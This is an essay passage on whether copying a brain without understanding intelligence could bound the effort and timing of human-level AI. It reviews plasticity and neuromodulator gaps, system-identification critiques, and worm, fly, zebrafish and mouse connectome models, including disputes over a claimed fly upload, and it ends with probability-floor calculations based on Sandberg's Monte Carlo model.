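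A neuron's appearance only sometimes indicates how it functions. The five main cell types in one part of the cerebellum have distinctive shapes. For a common type of cell in the cortex, some studies found that shape predicted firing pattern and others didn't. Some synapses are "silent", meaning they don't respond until something activates them, and they look just like active ones under an electron microscope. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Holler and others in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength in one area of mouse cortex. More results like that would let researchers infer much more from the scans.

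Plasticity rules are probably the least well known of the three, though many have been proposed. The rule summarized as "cells that fire together wire together" goes back to a 1949 suggestion by Donald Hebb. On its own, it makes synapses keep getting stronger, because a stronger synapse causes more joint activity, which strengthens it further, so modelers have to add something to stabilize it. In a more precise version, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires afterwards. But the simple form of this version gets the effects of rapid firing and bursts wrong. Some models of a single synapse now include more than thirty interacting substances, and about 200 seem to be involved in plasticity.

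Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what researchers had observed. They didn't know whether a model would also have to include the genes that neurons switch on as they learn. Experiments on this are difficult because the changes take hours or days and involve chemical reactions that are hard to follow in living tissue. A scan can't settle the question either, since it shows at most how strong a synapse was at death, not how it would have changed the next day. A mistake might be hard to notice, because a copy with the wrong plasticity rules could behave quite normally in its first week and then slowly deteriorate.

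### Glia and neuromodulators

The brain also contains glia, cells that researchers long regarded only as support for neurons. Waves of calcium spread through networks of glia and affect nearby neurons, which glia can both excite and inhibit. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it possible but not likely that an emulation would need to include glia. Including them would multiply the storage required by at least ten but add much less to the computation, because glia act over seconds and neurons over milliseconds.

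Neuromodulators are a bigger worry. These are chemicals, such as serotonin and dopamine, that change how neurons respond to other signals, often across a wide area. In 2008 researchers knew of more than 200 and were still finding new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom counted the receptors in the human genome that had no known partner and estimated that about 50 transmitters probably remained undiscovered. But researchers had recently found that a worm uses protons as a signal, and Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that a count of receptors might miss such mechanisms.

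Sandberg and Bostrom rated unknown neuromodulators as very likely to be necessary and only a minor problem to implement, and Koene told MIRI that he agreed. Yet they also wrote that making quantitative models of how neuromodulators act would be a sizeable challenge. These claims can both be right, because adding another chemical to a program is easy once somebody has found out what it does to each type of cell. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have reliable sensors for only about 12 to 15 of these chemicals in living tissue.

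A scan of a dead brain would also lose the brain's activity at the time of death, but this probably matters less. People have recovered their memories and personalities after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had stopped for a while, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to lose only its most recent memories.

### Koene's objection

Koene accepted most of the 2008 report's assumptions but denied that it was a roadmap, and he said nearly everyone involved agreed with him. He complained that it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and didn't explicitly address system identification, which means working out from measurements the rule by which a component turns inputs into outputs.

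He describes the method in terms of black boxes. Draw a boundary around some piece of the brain, decide which signals going in and out are of interest, and find a function that turns one into the other. Someone studying an unknown component on a computer chip would record whether its voltages were above or below a threshold and ignore the heat it gives off. Koene's example from the brain is Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Berger used Volterra expansions, which for a single input x and output y have the form

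y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) x(t−τ) + ΣΣ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t−τ₁) x(t−τ₂) + …

The function k₁ describes how much a spike that arrived τ milliseconds ago affects the output now, and k₂ describes the joint effect of pairs of spikes. Identifying the system means estimating these functions from recordings. A person could do this competently without any theory of how memory works, so Koene's objection does not rule out copying a brain without understanding intelligence.

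This criticism of the report is a little harsh. Sandberg and Bostrom did discuss fitting models to recordings, and they named estimating parameters from scans as a key research issue. But they mostly described the problem without offering a plan for solving it, while they described the microscopes in great detail. Koene's own plan is to break the brain into small subsystems, identify each one, and use the wiring map to put them back together. This would require extensive recordings from living brains as well as scans of dead ones, which is much more work than scanning alone.

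### Why watching is not enough

Recordings alone often can't identify a system, however long they are. Suppose neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B, and its activity c depends on theirs like this:

c = w_A × a + w_B × b

Suppose a researcher wants to know the strengths, w_A and w_B, of the connections from cells A and B to a third cell. A and B get their input from the same cell in the eye, so they always fire together and their activities, a and b, are always equal. If the third cell's activity, c, is always five times a, the recordings show only that w_A and w_B add up to 5. The strengths could be 2 and 3, 5 and 0, or 9 and −4. Another year of recording would not narrow this down, but the researcher could find both strengths by making A fire by itself.

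Real circuits are harder to work out because they contain feedback loops, in which C may also affect A. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think that researchers will need to stimulate or silence neurons as well as observe them. Researchers can do this very precisely with fine electrodes, but only for two cells at a time, which is too slow for large circuits. They can reach many more cells with optogenetics, which uses light-sensitive proteins to switch neurons on or off with light. However, they usually record the response by imaging calcium, which often misses individual spikes.

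The ambiguity matters because settings that all fit what the researcher has already seen can produce different behavior in other cases. If A fires without B, a copy with strengths of 5 and 0 will behave very differently from one with 2 and 3. The case for emulation over simulation was that a copy of the mechanism would keep working in new situations, and a copy with the wrong strengths loses that advantage.

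Different combinations of ion channels can also produce the same firing in a single neuron. But Sandberg and Bostrom report that the good combinations are fairly isolated from one another, so a modeler who picks values between two good settings may get a bad one.

Recording every neuron in people and other large mammals will probably remain impossible for a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues propose instead working out how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying what they learn to scans of bigger brains. Nobody yet knows whether rules learned from a fish would hold for a human cortex.

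### The neuroscientist and the microprocessor

Many neuroscientists believe that what they mainly lack is data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) pointed out that even with the data, nobody could check whether the resulting theories of the brain were right. So they tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

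Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It has 3,510 transistors, compared with billions in a recent desktop processor. They ran an emulation of the chip, treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors, and applied a wide range of popular analysis methods to it as if it were an animal. According to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), a paper about tinnitus, every method gave results strikingly similar to those neuroscientists get from brains, but none revealed how the chip works. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) suggests that researchers should test more of their tools on fully known systems like this one.

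Suppose a researcher disables one transistor at a time and finds one that Donkey Kong needs to start but the other two games don't. The transistor has no special connection with Donkey Kong, even though the result looks like finding the brain area for a skill. It may help to add numbers in a way that the other games happen not to need.

This result is discouraging for understanding brains, but much less so for copying them. The chip in the experiment was itself a copy, and it ran Donkey Kong perfectly well even though the analysis failed to explain how. Advocates of emulation hope for almost exactly this with brains, a copy that works even if nobody can explain how.

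The chip example supports the claim that a correct model of the parts can reproduce the whole without a theory of the whole, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can get a correct model of a brain's parts. Whoever emulates a chip knows its complete wiring and what a transistor does. Neurons, by contrast, come in hundreds of poorly described types and change their connections as a person learns.

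The result also makes it look harder for the copiers to find out roughly what a piece of brain does so that they can test a model of it. If the usual methods can't show roughly what 3,510 transistors do, the copiers may have to test their models mainly by comparing behavior.

### Mandelbaum's argument

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that a connectome, or wiring diagram of the brain, would not be enough to reproduce a mind, because it omits differences below the level of neurons that affect psychology. Neuromodulators can make a neuron switch from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or delirious within minutes, probably without changing a single connection. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behavior.

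Mandelbaum concludes that defenders of emulation have two options. They can accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which consciousness depends on the particular biology of brains and a computer might not have it at all. Or they can become what he calls subneural functionalists, who hold that the parts that matter are smaller than neurons. He thinks the second option is possible but ruins the appeal of the project, because the smaller the parts, the more one has to know and copy.

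He is clearly right that the wiring alone isn't enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom never said it was, so it is less clear that his argument counts against them. Their level 5 includes the state of neuromodulation, their level 6 adds chemical concentrations, and they call modeling these interactions "probably crucial". The argument works better against popular accounts that equate a person with their connectome.

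The drug examples also don't imply that a copy must include individual molecules. A sleeping pill shows that the concentration of some chemical matters, and a model could represent that concentration with one number for each small region of the brain. This adds variables but doesn't necessarily require a finer level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom think a fairly coarse grid would be enough for chemicals that spread quickly and widely.

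Mandelbaum also says that modeling the brain below the level of the neuron conflicts with non-organicism, the assumption that copying a brain requires knowing only its parts and how they interact. That seems wrong, or at least badly put. Modeling a thousand proteins requires knowing more about the parts, but it requires no more theory of how the whole brain thinks. The added detail instead casts doubt on the assumptions that researchers can understand the parts well enough and that a computer can run the result.

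He also argues that desires seem to involve feelings, so a copy without feelings might have no desires and therefore do nothing. This would matter for human-level AI, since such a copy couldn't do a person's work. But the answer to Searle applies here too. A copy that behaves as the brain does will act whether or not it feels anything. If it does nothing, the copiers probably left something out.

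### The price of going down a level

The usual reply to all these worries is that researchers can always copy the brain in finer detail. If modelling neurons isn't enough, they can model the chemistry, and if that isn't enough, they can model the molecules. This is quite a strong defence of the claim that emulation is possible, since at some level of detail a copy presumably includes everything that matters.

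Up to level 9, each more detailed level requires between ten and ten thousand times as much computing as the one before. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, runs at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so a level 9 model would need over 500 billion of them to run in real time. Just storing the molecules at level 10 would take about 20,000 times Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of the world's digital storage in 2025. Detailed simulations of molecules typically cover nanoseconds, or a few microseconds at best, while the processes that matter in a neuron often take milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

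The reply also makes the argument too easy to defend. Whenever a copy fails, its builders can say it wasn't detailed enough. They may be right, but even then nobody learns from the failure how much effort success would take.

Researchers could use the lower levels with less computing by simulating a small piece of brain in as much detail as they can manage, simulating the same piece more coarsely, and comparing the two. If the results match, they can leave the extra detail out of the full model. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend this, and the two workshop participants who mentioned levels 8 and 9 expected later emulations to run mostly on levels 4 and 5. The method should work well for fast, local effects. It would be less convincing for a chemical that acts across the whole brain, or for changes that take weeks, because a small piece simulated for a few seconds might not show them.

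### One claim or several

"Copying without understanding" combines several claims, some much better supported than others. The claim that the copiers need no theory of intelligence withstands the criticism. Koene accepts it, the microprocessor experiment illustrates it, and Mandelbaum's examples concern missing ingredients rather than a missing theory.

The claim that copying a brain requires no understanding of its parts is false for any copy that a foreseeable computer could run. Researchers would need the input-output and plasticity rules of a great many kinds of cell, which they don't have. Koene asks whether being able to model something well isn't already a way of understanding it. If it is, researchers will have to understand a great deal about neurons, even if they never understand thought.

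Some proponents of brain emulation also claim that they don't need to know in advance which details matter. Perhaps they're right, if they can build a copy, compare it with the animal, and add whatever seems to be missing. But nobody knows how many rounds of this it would take, so a person who relies on this approach can't also claim to know how much work is left.

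## What worm, fly and mouse brains have shown

If a map of the neurons provides nearly everything needed to copy a brain, researchers should be able to copy small animals first. They have complete wiring maps of a worm and a fruit fly, a map of a larval zebrafish that they are still checking, and a map of a tiny piece of mouse cortex. They have modeled all or part of each animal. Nobody has made a copy that does everything its animal does, and the reasons vary by animal.

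### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. It crawls, searches for food, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, which included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. The work took 15 years, because their computer had 64 KB of memory and they ended up tracing neurons on printed images with colored pens. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the map combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms.

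OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, tried to turn the map into a digital animal. Its model ranges from ion channels to the body, and the digital worm can crawl. But experimenters had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modelers borrowed values from other species. Signals in the model also ran only from the neurons to the body, so the digital worm could not sense the results of its own movements. It does not yet follow chemicals or warmth, and it does not learn.

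BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, does send signals both ways. It includes 136 of the neurons, divides each into compartments less than two micrometres long, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Its builders matched five model neurons to electrical recordings of real ones and assigned values to the others by functional group. They also compared how the activity of different neurons rose and fell together in the model and in living worms, and got a mean squared error of 0.076. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so the typical error was about

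√0.076 ≈ 0.28

which is a fairly rough match. It is also a weaker check than it sounds, because the builders had tuned the synapses to reproduce that activity. The digital worm does zigzag toward a chemical as a real one would, but that is the only behavior it has.

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring, to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. The error shrank steadily as they added data, and from this trend they estimated that predicting 180 time steps ahead instead of 20 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even that would produce a simulation rather than an emulation, because the networks' internal workings don't have to match the worm's.

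### Why nobody has emulated it

Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm. Researchers have had a map of its wiring for forty years and still have no working emulation, so the critics conclude that knowing the wiring is not enough to emulate a brain.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release substances that act outside synapses. Many of these are neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers, and the worm's genome encodes more than 300. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

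Schons answers the critics by arguing that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head is only 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second as it crawls, while its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. He estimates that the best recordings capture about half the neurons in worms that cannot move and less than a third in worms that can. The figure for moving worms may be slightly too low, since Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 data set that covers about 150 head neurons in freely moving worms, about half the worm's total, though at fewer than two images per second. Electrodes are far faster than imaging, but researchers have to cut the worm open to use them and can record only one or a few cells at a time.

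Both explanations imply that the wiring alone isn't enough, since Schons's also requires recordings. The remaining dispute is whether wiring and good recordings together would be enough, or whether a copy must also track things such as neuropeptides that recordings of electrical activity don't show.

An experiment that Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 could settle much of this. Researchers would systematically stimulate the worm's neurons and record the effects until they had worked out how each one's output depends on its inputs. Haspel and colleagues expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments and have not published a budget. If a model fitted to the results correctly predicts how new worms respond to new stimulation, the obstacle was a lack of recordings. If it fails despite nearly complete data, something else is missing, and modelers can add neuropeptides or better maps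 of gap junctions and see what helps.

As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so data pooled from hundreds of worms might not describe any of them accurately. To check this, researchers would need the wiring and the recordings from the same worm. They could then test whether a model of that worm outperforms one built from the pooled data.

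Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for about forty years and still have not emulated the worm. This is weaker evidence against brain emulation than it first appears, because they could not stimulate worm neurons with light until 2005, and large-scale recording came even later. But it is evidence against the view that mapping the brain is the hard part.

### The fruit fly

The fly has been much kinder to the idea that wiring reveals function. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a running model of it the same year. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the 2025 report that supplies much of the evidence here, so its account of his model is partly his own.)

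The model is remarkably simple. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and every neuron has the same threshold, the same time constant and so on. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i in the map. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Other researchers had predicted these signs from microscope images. W is a single number for the whole brain, and the only one that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times per second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

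If every synapse is treated as equally strong, a connection with 50 synapses always has ten times the effect of one with five. Real synapses vary in strength, and Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the map also leaves out how long each synapse delays a signal.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding and on antennal grooming, in which a fly brushes its antennae with its forelegs. They activated taste neurons or the antenna's touch neurons in the model, recorded which other neurons responded, and repeated this with particular neurons switched off. They compared the results with calcium imaging and with real flies whose corresponding neurons they had silenced or activated. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right. It also correctly predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

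This is probably the best evidence so far for copying without understanding. A person with no theory of why flies eat could have got most of these results from a wiring map, a list of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and one tuned number. But the tests cover only two circuits, both of which researchers already knew well. The model leaves out learning, gap junctions and hunger, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory. Its neurons never fire spontaneously, and Schons reports that most of the virtual brain was silent so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding. The tests don't show what the model would do with the whole brain active, as it is in a living fly.

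Lappalainen and colleagues dealt with the missing values differently in a model of fly vision, also from 2024. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit in hundreds of columns, so they built a network of about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns from maps of small regions. They didn't know the neurons' time constants or the synapses' strengths, so they had a computer adjust these until the network could detect motion in clips from an animated film. They did not train it on recordings from flies, yet its cells came to respond much as real ones do. For example, the cells that signal the direction of motion in a fly also did so in the model. When the researchers gave the network the wrong synapse signs or wiring, its cells responded much less like real ones.

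So wiring and a task together can determine values that neither could alone, which could help modelers avoid recording every neuron. But the method works only if they know what the circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues knew that this one detects motion. Nobody could specify the equivalent task for most of the human cortex, and doing so would require the functional understanding that brain copying was supposed to make unnecessary. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, adds that the model doesn't describe any particular fly, because its circuit is a template drawn from many repeats.

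### An "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean off dust, and eats, beside a flickering picture of its brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

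Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company built its virtual fly from existing parts: Shiu's brain model, the vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. Shiu also worked on the project. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads a few of the neurons that carry the brain's commands. Two of these steer the fly and another sets its forward speed. Real flies have more than a thousand such command neurons.

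A controller in the body model moves the legs. Other people had already trained it to walk like a fly, and the brain model only sends it commands like "go forward". In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon's model has none of them. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay, argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain model and produce much the same video.

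Eon Systems had conceded much of this. Its team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, called the visual system's activity somewhat "decorative", and wrote that the work does not prove that structure alone can produce the fly's full behavior. Andregg told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. He also defended the word "upload" by saying there are different levels of uploading. The critics replied that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it.

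The critics have the stronger argument here. It is reasonable to talk about levels, and Sandberg and Bostrom do so too, but anyone who makes a claim about levels needs to specify which one. Eon's fly has no plasticity, so it would not qualify even as a minimal emulation under the 2025 report's criteria.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team responded by connecting a worm's wiring to a fly's body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) describe feeding the worm network sensory signals from the fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walks very much like a fly, but the worm's wiring can't be the reason, because worms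 have no legs. Editors at the journal eLife judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

Eon did not train its fly in this way, so its connectome may still have contributed to the fly's behavior, but the sphinx shows that lifelike walking isn't enough to establish that it did. An easy control for any such demonstration is to swap in the wrong brain. If the simulated animal behaves just as well, its behavior is no evidence that the right brain contributed anything.

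Eon's model had no nerve cord, although researchers had already mapped a fly's brain and nerve cord together. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents this complete map of a single male fly. Zanichelli and colleagues reported its release in 2025. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that a second team published a similar map, with about 160,000 neurons, in June 2026. By September 2026 hobbyists had posted videos of the male connectome playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault found that the Beat Saber fly was overtrained on a single song and made little use of visual input. In other projects, he found, the program trained on top of the connectome was so flexible that the connectome hardly mattered. He considers a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

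Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) used the nerve cord more carefully in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*. A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm without receiving one, and nobody knew the structure of the one for walking in any animal. Pugliese and colleagues simulated the nerve cord and activated its command neurons to see which would make the leg neurons fire rhythmically. The one with the strongest effect was already known to experimenters as a command neuron for walking. They then pruned the network to a minimal circuit of two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron that still produced a rhythm. This rhythm came from the simulated wiring, whereas a controller produced the walking in Eon's demonstration. Experimenters can now look for the same three neurons at work in living flies.

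A method that works on a fly's brain using only synapse counts might do considerably worse on a mammal's, though. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, while much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

### Predicting a fish

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at once. The ZAPBench benchmark, which Lueckmann and colleagues published in 2025, contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 of one fish's roughly 100,000 neurons. A gel held the fish's head still while researchers showed it moving patterns, flashes and other scenes in nine conditions. The task is to predict the activity that comes next, and the score is the average size of the errors.

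Immer and colleagues trained a model on raw video of a fish's brain, without first separating it into neurons. They trained on 70% of the recording, drawn from eight of the nine conditions, and kept all of the ninth for testing. The model beat methods that follow individual neurons when both were given only a short stretch of past activity, but with a longer stretch the two did about equally well. In the ninth condition, the model predicted the next step better than later ones. Training it first on recordings of two other fish didn't help.

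Even with a perfect score, the model would not be an emulation. It has no body, no wiring and no direct representation of what the fish sees, and it predicts one image per second, about a hundredth of the speed needed to follow the fastest neurons. The model may be most useful once researchers finish mapping the wiring of this same fish, which Zanichelli and colleagues expected within about a year. Anyone could then compare predictions made with and without the map. With wiring and whole-brain activity from a single vertebrate, that comparison would be a much fairer test than any done so far with the worm.

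A smaller study gives some reason for optimism. In 2024 Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one zebrafish's brainstem, part of the system that holds the eyes in position. They built a very simple model of the circuit, using synapse counts to set the connection strengths and earlier experiments to work out which cells excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. As with the fly, synapse counts helped predict a surprising amount about a circuit whose function was already known.

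### A piece of a mouse and a very large model

Researchers have a detailed map of a small piece of mouse brain, but no copy of a brain. The MICrONS project reconstructed a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is nearly as many neurons as in a fly's whole brain, but only about 0.2% of those in a mouse's. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, which is 2 or 3% of the brain.

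Unlike a whole animal, a tissue block also gets many of its connections from neurons outside it, so a modeler has to invent their signals, and it has no behavior of its own to check the model against. Existing models of mouse cortex cover single regions, and their builders used algorithms to fill in much of the wiring. Schons gives 50,000 neurons for a model of a column of the visual cortex, while the Allen Institute, a Seattle research nonprofit that helped with the MICrONS map, gives 230,000. They may be counting different parts of the same model.

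At the opposite extreme, in 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It used 14,000 GPUs, the processors that also run most AI, and took two minutes to compute each second of brain time. The team simulated about five minutes of brain time, which at that speed took about ten hours.

The model had little in common with any particular human brain except the number of neurons. Schons explains that the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, which is far too coarse to show a single cell. They also cut the number of synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. Nobody can check the result neuron by neuron, because no such recordings of a whole human brain exist. The model is good evidence that a computer can keep track of 86 billion simple units, but it provides very little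 evidence about copying a person.

A programmer can add neurons by changing a number, but giving them the right connections and properties requires measurements. Schons mentions that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, enough for six worms. If neuron count were what mattered, someone could have finished a worm model before anyone began the first fruit fly model. The Fudan model has more than 500,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's fly model, yet Shiu's is much more informative, because its wiring came from an animal and experiments on other flies could prove its predictions wrong.

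### No full recording and no agreed test

Zanichelli and colleagues apply their 90% threshold for a whole brain to both recordings and models. By that standard, nobody has recorded any animal's whole brain at once in enough detail to distinguish every neuron and every spike. Calcium imaging covers roughly 80% of the larval zebrafish's brain but is too slow to catch individual spikes. Voltage imaging is faster but has reached only about a quarter to a third of the neurons in that brain, and the data come from one fish. Most recordings last minutes or hours, so they could miss anything an animal learns over a week.

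Another difficulty is that the best data come from different species. The fly has the best wiring map, but the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through its brain scatter light and make deep imaging difficult. The zebrafish has the best recordings of brain activity, but researchers are still proofreading its wiring map. The worm is the easiest to stimulate cell by cell, but it won't hold still, and most of its neurons are thought to send graded signals instead of spikes, so findings from it may not apply to other animals. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect wiring, activity, chemistry and responses to stimulation from the same individuals.

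Researchers also have no agreed way to tell when a copy has succeeded. BAAIWorm's builders used correlations and a zigzag path, Shiu's team counted correct predictions, ZAPBench scores predictions of the next brain image, and Eon showed a video. These results can't be ranked against one another. The 2025 report scored existing models on ten dimensions. None did well on all of them, and on some no model scored at all.

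Zanichelli and colleagues would like tests that combine behavior in a body with responses to controlled interference, such as silencing a neuron. Carboncopies wants researchers to check whether a model's small circuits produce the same rhythms as real ones. Interference seems the most useful of these tests, because a model that has only learned to imitate the animal need not fail in the same way when a neuron is silenced. But someone would still have to decide how many such tests a copy must pass, and how closely it must match the animal. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly in three to eight years. Without an agreed test, people may well disagree about whether this has been achieved.

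## What a sufficient route does and does not bound

If copying a brain would produce human-level AI, then building human-level AI can't require more effort than copying a brain, because the easiest method takes no more effort than any other method that works. But nobody can put a number on this limit without first estimating how much effort the copying would take.

The conclusion also applies only to the cheapest way to build human-level AI. People could spend more, just as the town that needed a bridge could pay twice the price of a stone bridge for a steel one that collapses.

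### Ideas, computation, money and time

An upper bound is a figure that the true amount won't exceed. Building human-level AI takes ideas, computation, money and time, and the copying argument bounds some of these much better than others.

The emulation argument is most useful for bounding the number of new ideas needed. If a copy would work, people need no breakthroughs in the theory of intelligence, but the argument puts no limit on how many discoveries they need to make about cells. The essayist Tim Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, thinks the comparison with computer emulators is misleading. Programmers write an emulator because it is much simpler than the software it runs, and they can copy that software unchanged. Tyler argues that most of a brain's complexity is instead in its small parts and environment, while its large-scale structure mostly organizes itself, so the copiers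 would have to work out the complicated part themselves. He probably underestimates how much a scan would provide, since an adult's synapses record decades of learning that nobody would have to work out. But he is right that copying a brain could still take many new ideas, even if it takes no theory of thought.

The computation needed to run the copy has an upper bound only once somebody fixes the level of detail.

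The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its stages. If four of five stages cost at most $1 billion each and nobody can price the fifth, the route has no known upper bound. Knowing that the total is finite doesn't help, because it could still be larger than the world economy. Pricing some of the stages does give a minimum cost for the route, but another route to human-level AI may be cheaper. A partly priced route therefore doesn't bound the cost of human-level AI in either direction.

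Time is even harder to bound. Some stages can overlap, while others have to wait for the one before. A hundred microscopes can scan a brain faster than one, but watching how a synapse changes over a week still takes a week. Even a reliable estimate of ten years counts from the day work starts, so it gives no completion date for a project that nobody has funded.

### A floor under the chance

The copying argument can still say something about dates, if one asks about chances instead of deadlines. Human-level AI arrives when the first route to it succeeds. Call that date T, and call the date when emulation succeeds T_E. If emulation has succeeded by some date d, then human-level AI exists by then, so

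P(T ≤ d) ≥ P(T_E ≤ d)

Here is an invented example. Suppose that emulation requires five stages: a scan, a wiring map, rules for the cells, a large enough computer, and a simulated body. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being ready by 2070, given that the others before it on the list are. The chance that all five are ready is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So the chance of human-level AI by 2070 is at least about 33%. Now add a second route, such as conventional AI research, with an independent 30% chance of success by the same date. Human-level AI fails to arrive only if both routes fail, so the total is

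1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.53

The routes may not be independent. If the second succeeded only when emulation did, the total would be 33%, and if the two never succeeded together, it would be 63%. However much they overlap, the total can't fall below the 33% from emulation alone.

This sets a minimum probability but no date by which human-level AI must arrive. In the other 47% of cases, it might arrive in 2071, in 2500 or never.

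The floor also depends heavily on the chance of each stage. At 90% per stage it would be 59%, and at 60% it would be only 8%. If nobody can estimate the chance of one of the five stages, and the other four are at 80% each, the floor could be anywhere between zero and 0.8⁴, or 41%. A cautious person could then claim a floor of only zero, even with good estimates for the other four.

### Sandberg's model

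Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 report on brain emulation, later tried a calculation of this kind with more realistic inputs in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He simulated 100,000 possible futures, drawing each uncertain input at random. In each future, emulation arrives once all three of these are available: enough affordable computing, a scan of a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

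T_E = max(T_hardware, T_scan, T_neuroscience)

For the hardware, Sandberg sampled a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a level of detail near level 5, give or take a level. Level 5 tracks voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron. He then used a curve fitted to past computer prices to find the year when the budget would buy enough computing. For the scan, he assumed that serious work would start at a random time in the next 30 years and take about ten years, give or take ten, based on projects like the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that the neuroscience would start at the same time, but gave its duration a spread of 30 years.

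Among the futures in which emulation ever arrived, half had it by 2064, a quarter by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. In 20% of all futures it never arrived, because computers stopped improving too soon. A floor has to count those failures too, so the model's chance of emulation by 2064 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Even 40% is too high to use as a floor. The model assumes that turning a scan into a working brain is a solvable problem, and Sandberg says he can't estimate the probability that it isn't. For a reader who gives the problem an even chance of being solvable, the 40% falls to 20%.

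The past price of computing is the best-measured input, but the results depend a lot on how one extrapolates it. With an older set of price data, 51% of futures never reached emulation, and the median date among the rest was 2059. With a pure exponential curve, the median moved to 2115. The exponential gave a later date, even though it never levels off, because it followed the slower long-run trend and largely missed the faster progress after 2000.

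Some of the model's computing futures also seem physically impossible. At the top of its 90% range for 2100, one dollar buys about 3 × 10⁵² operations per second. Sandberg cites a limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that uses single atoms as bits, so one dollar would have to buy about three billion tonnes of computer.

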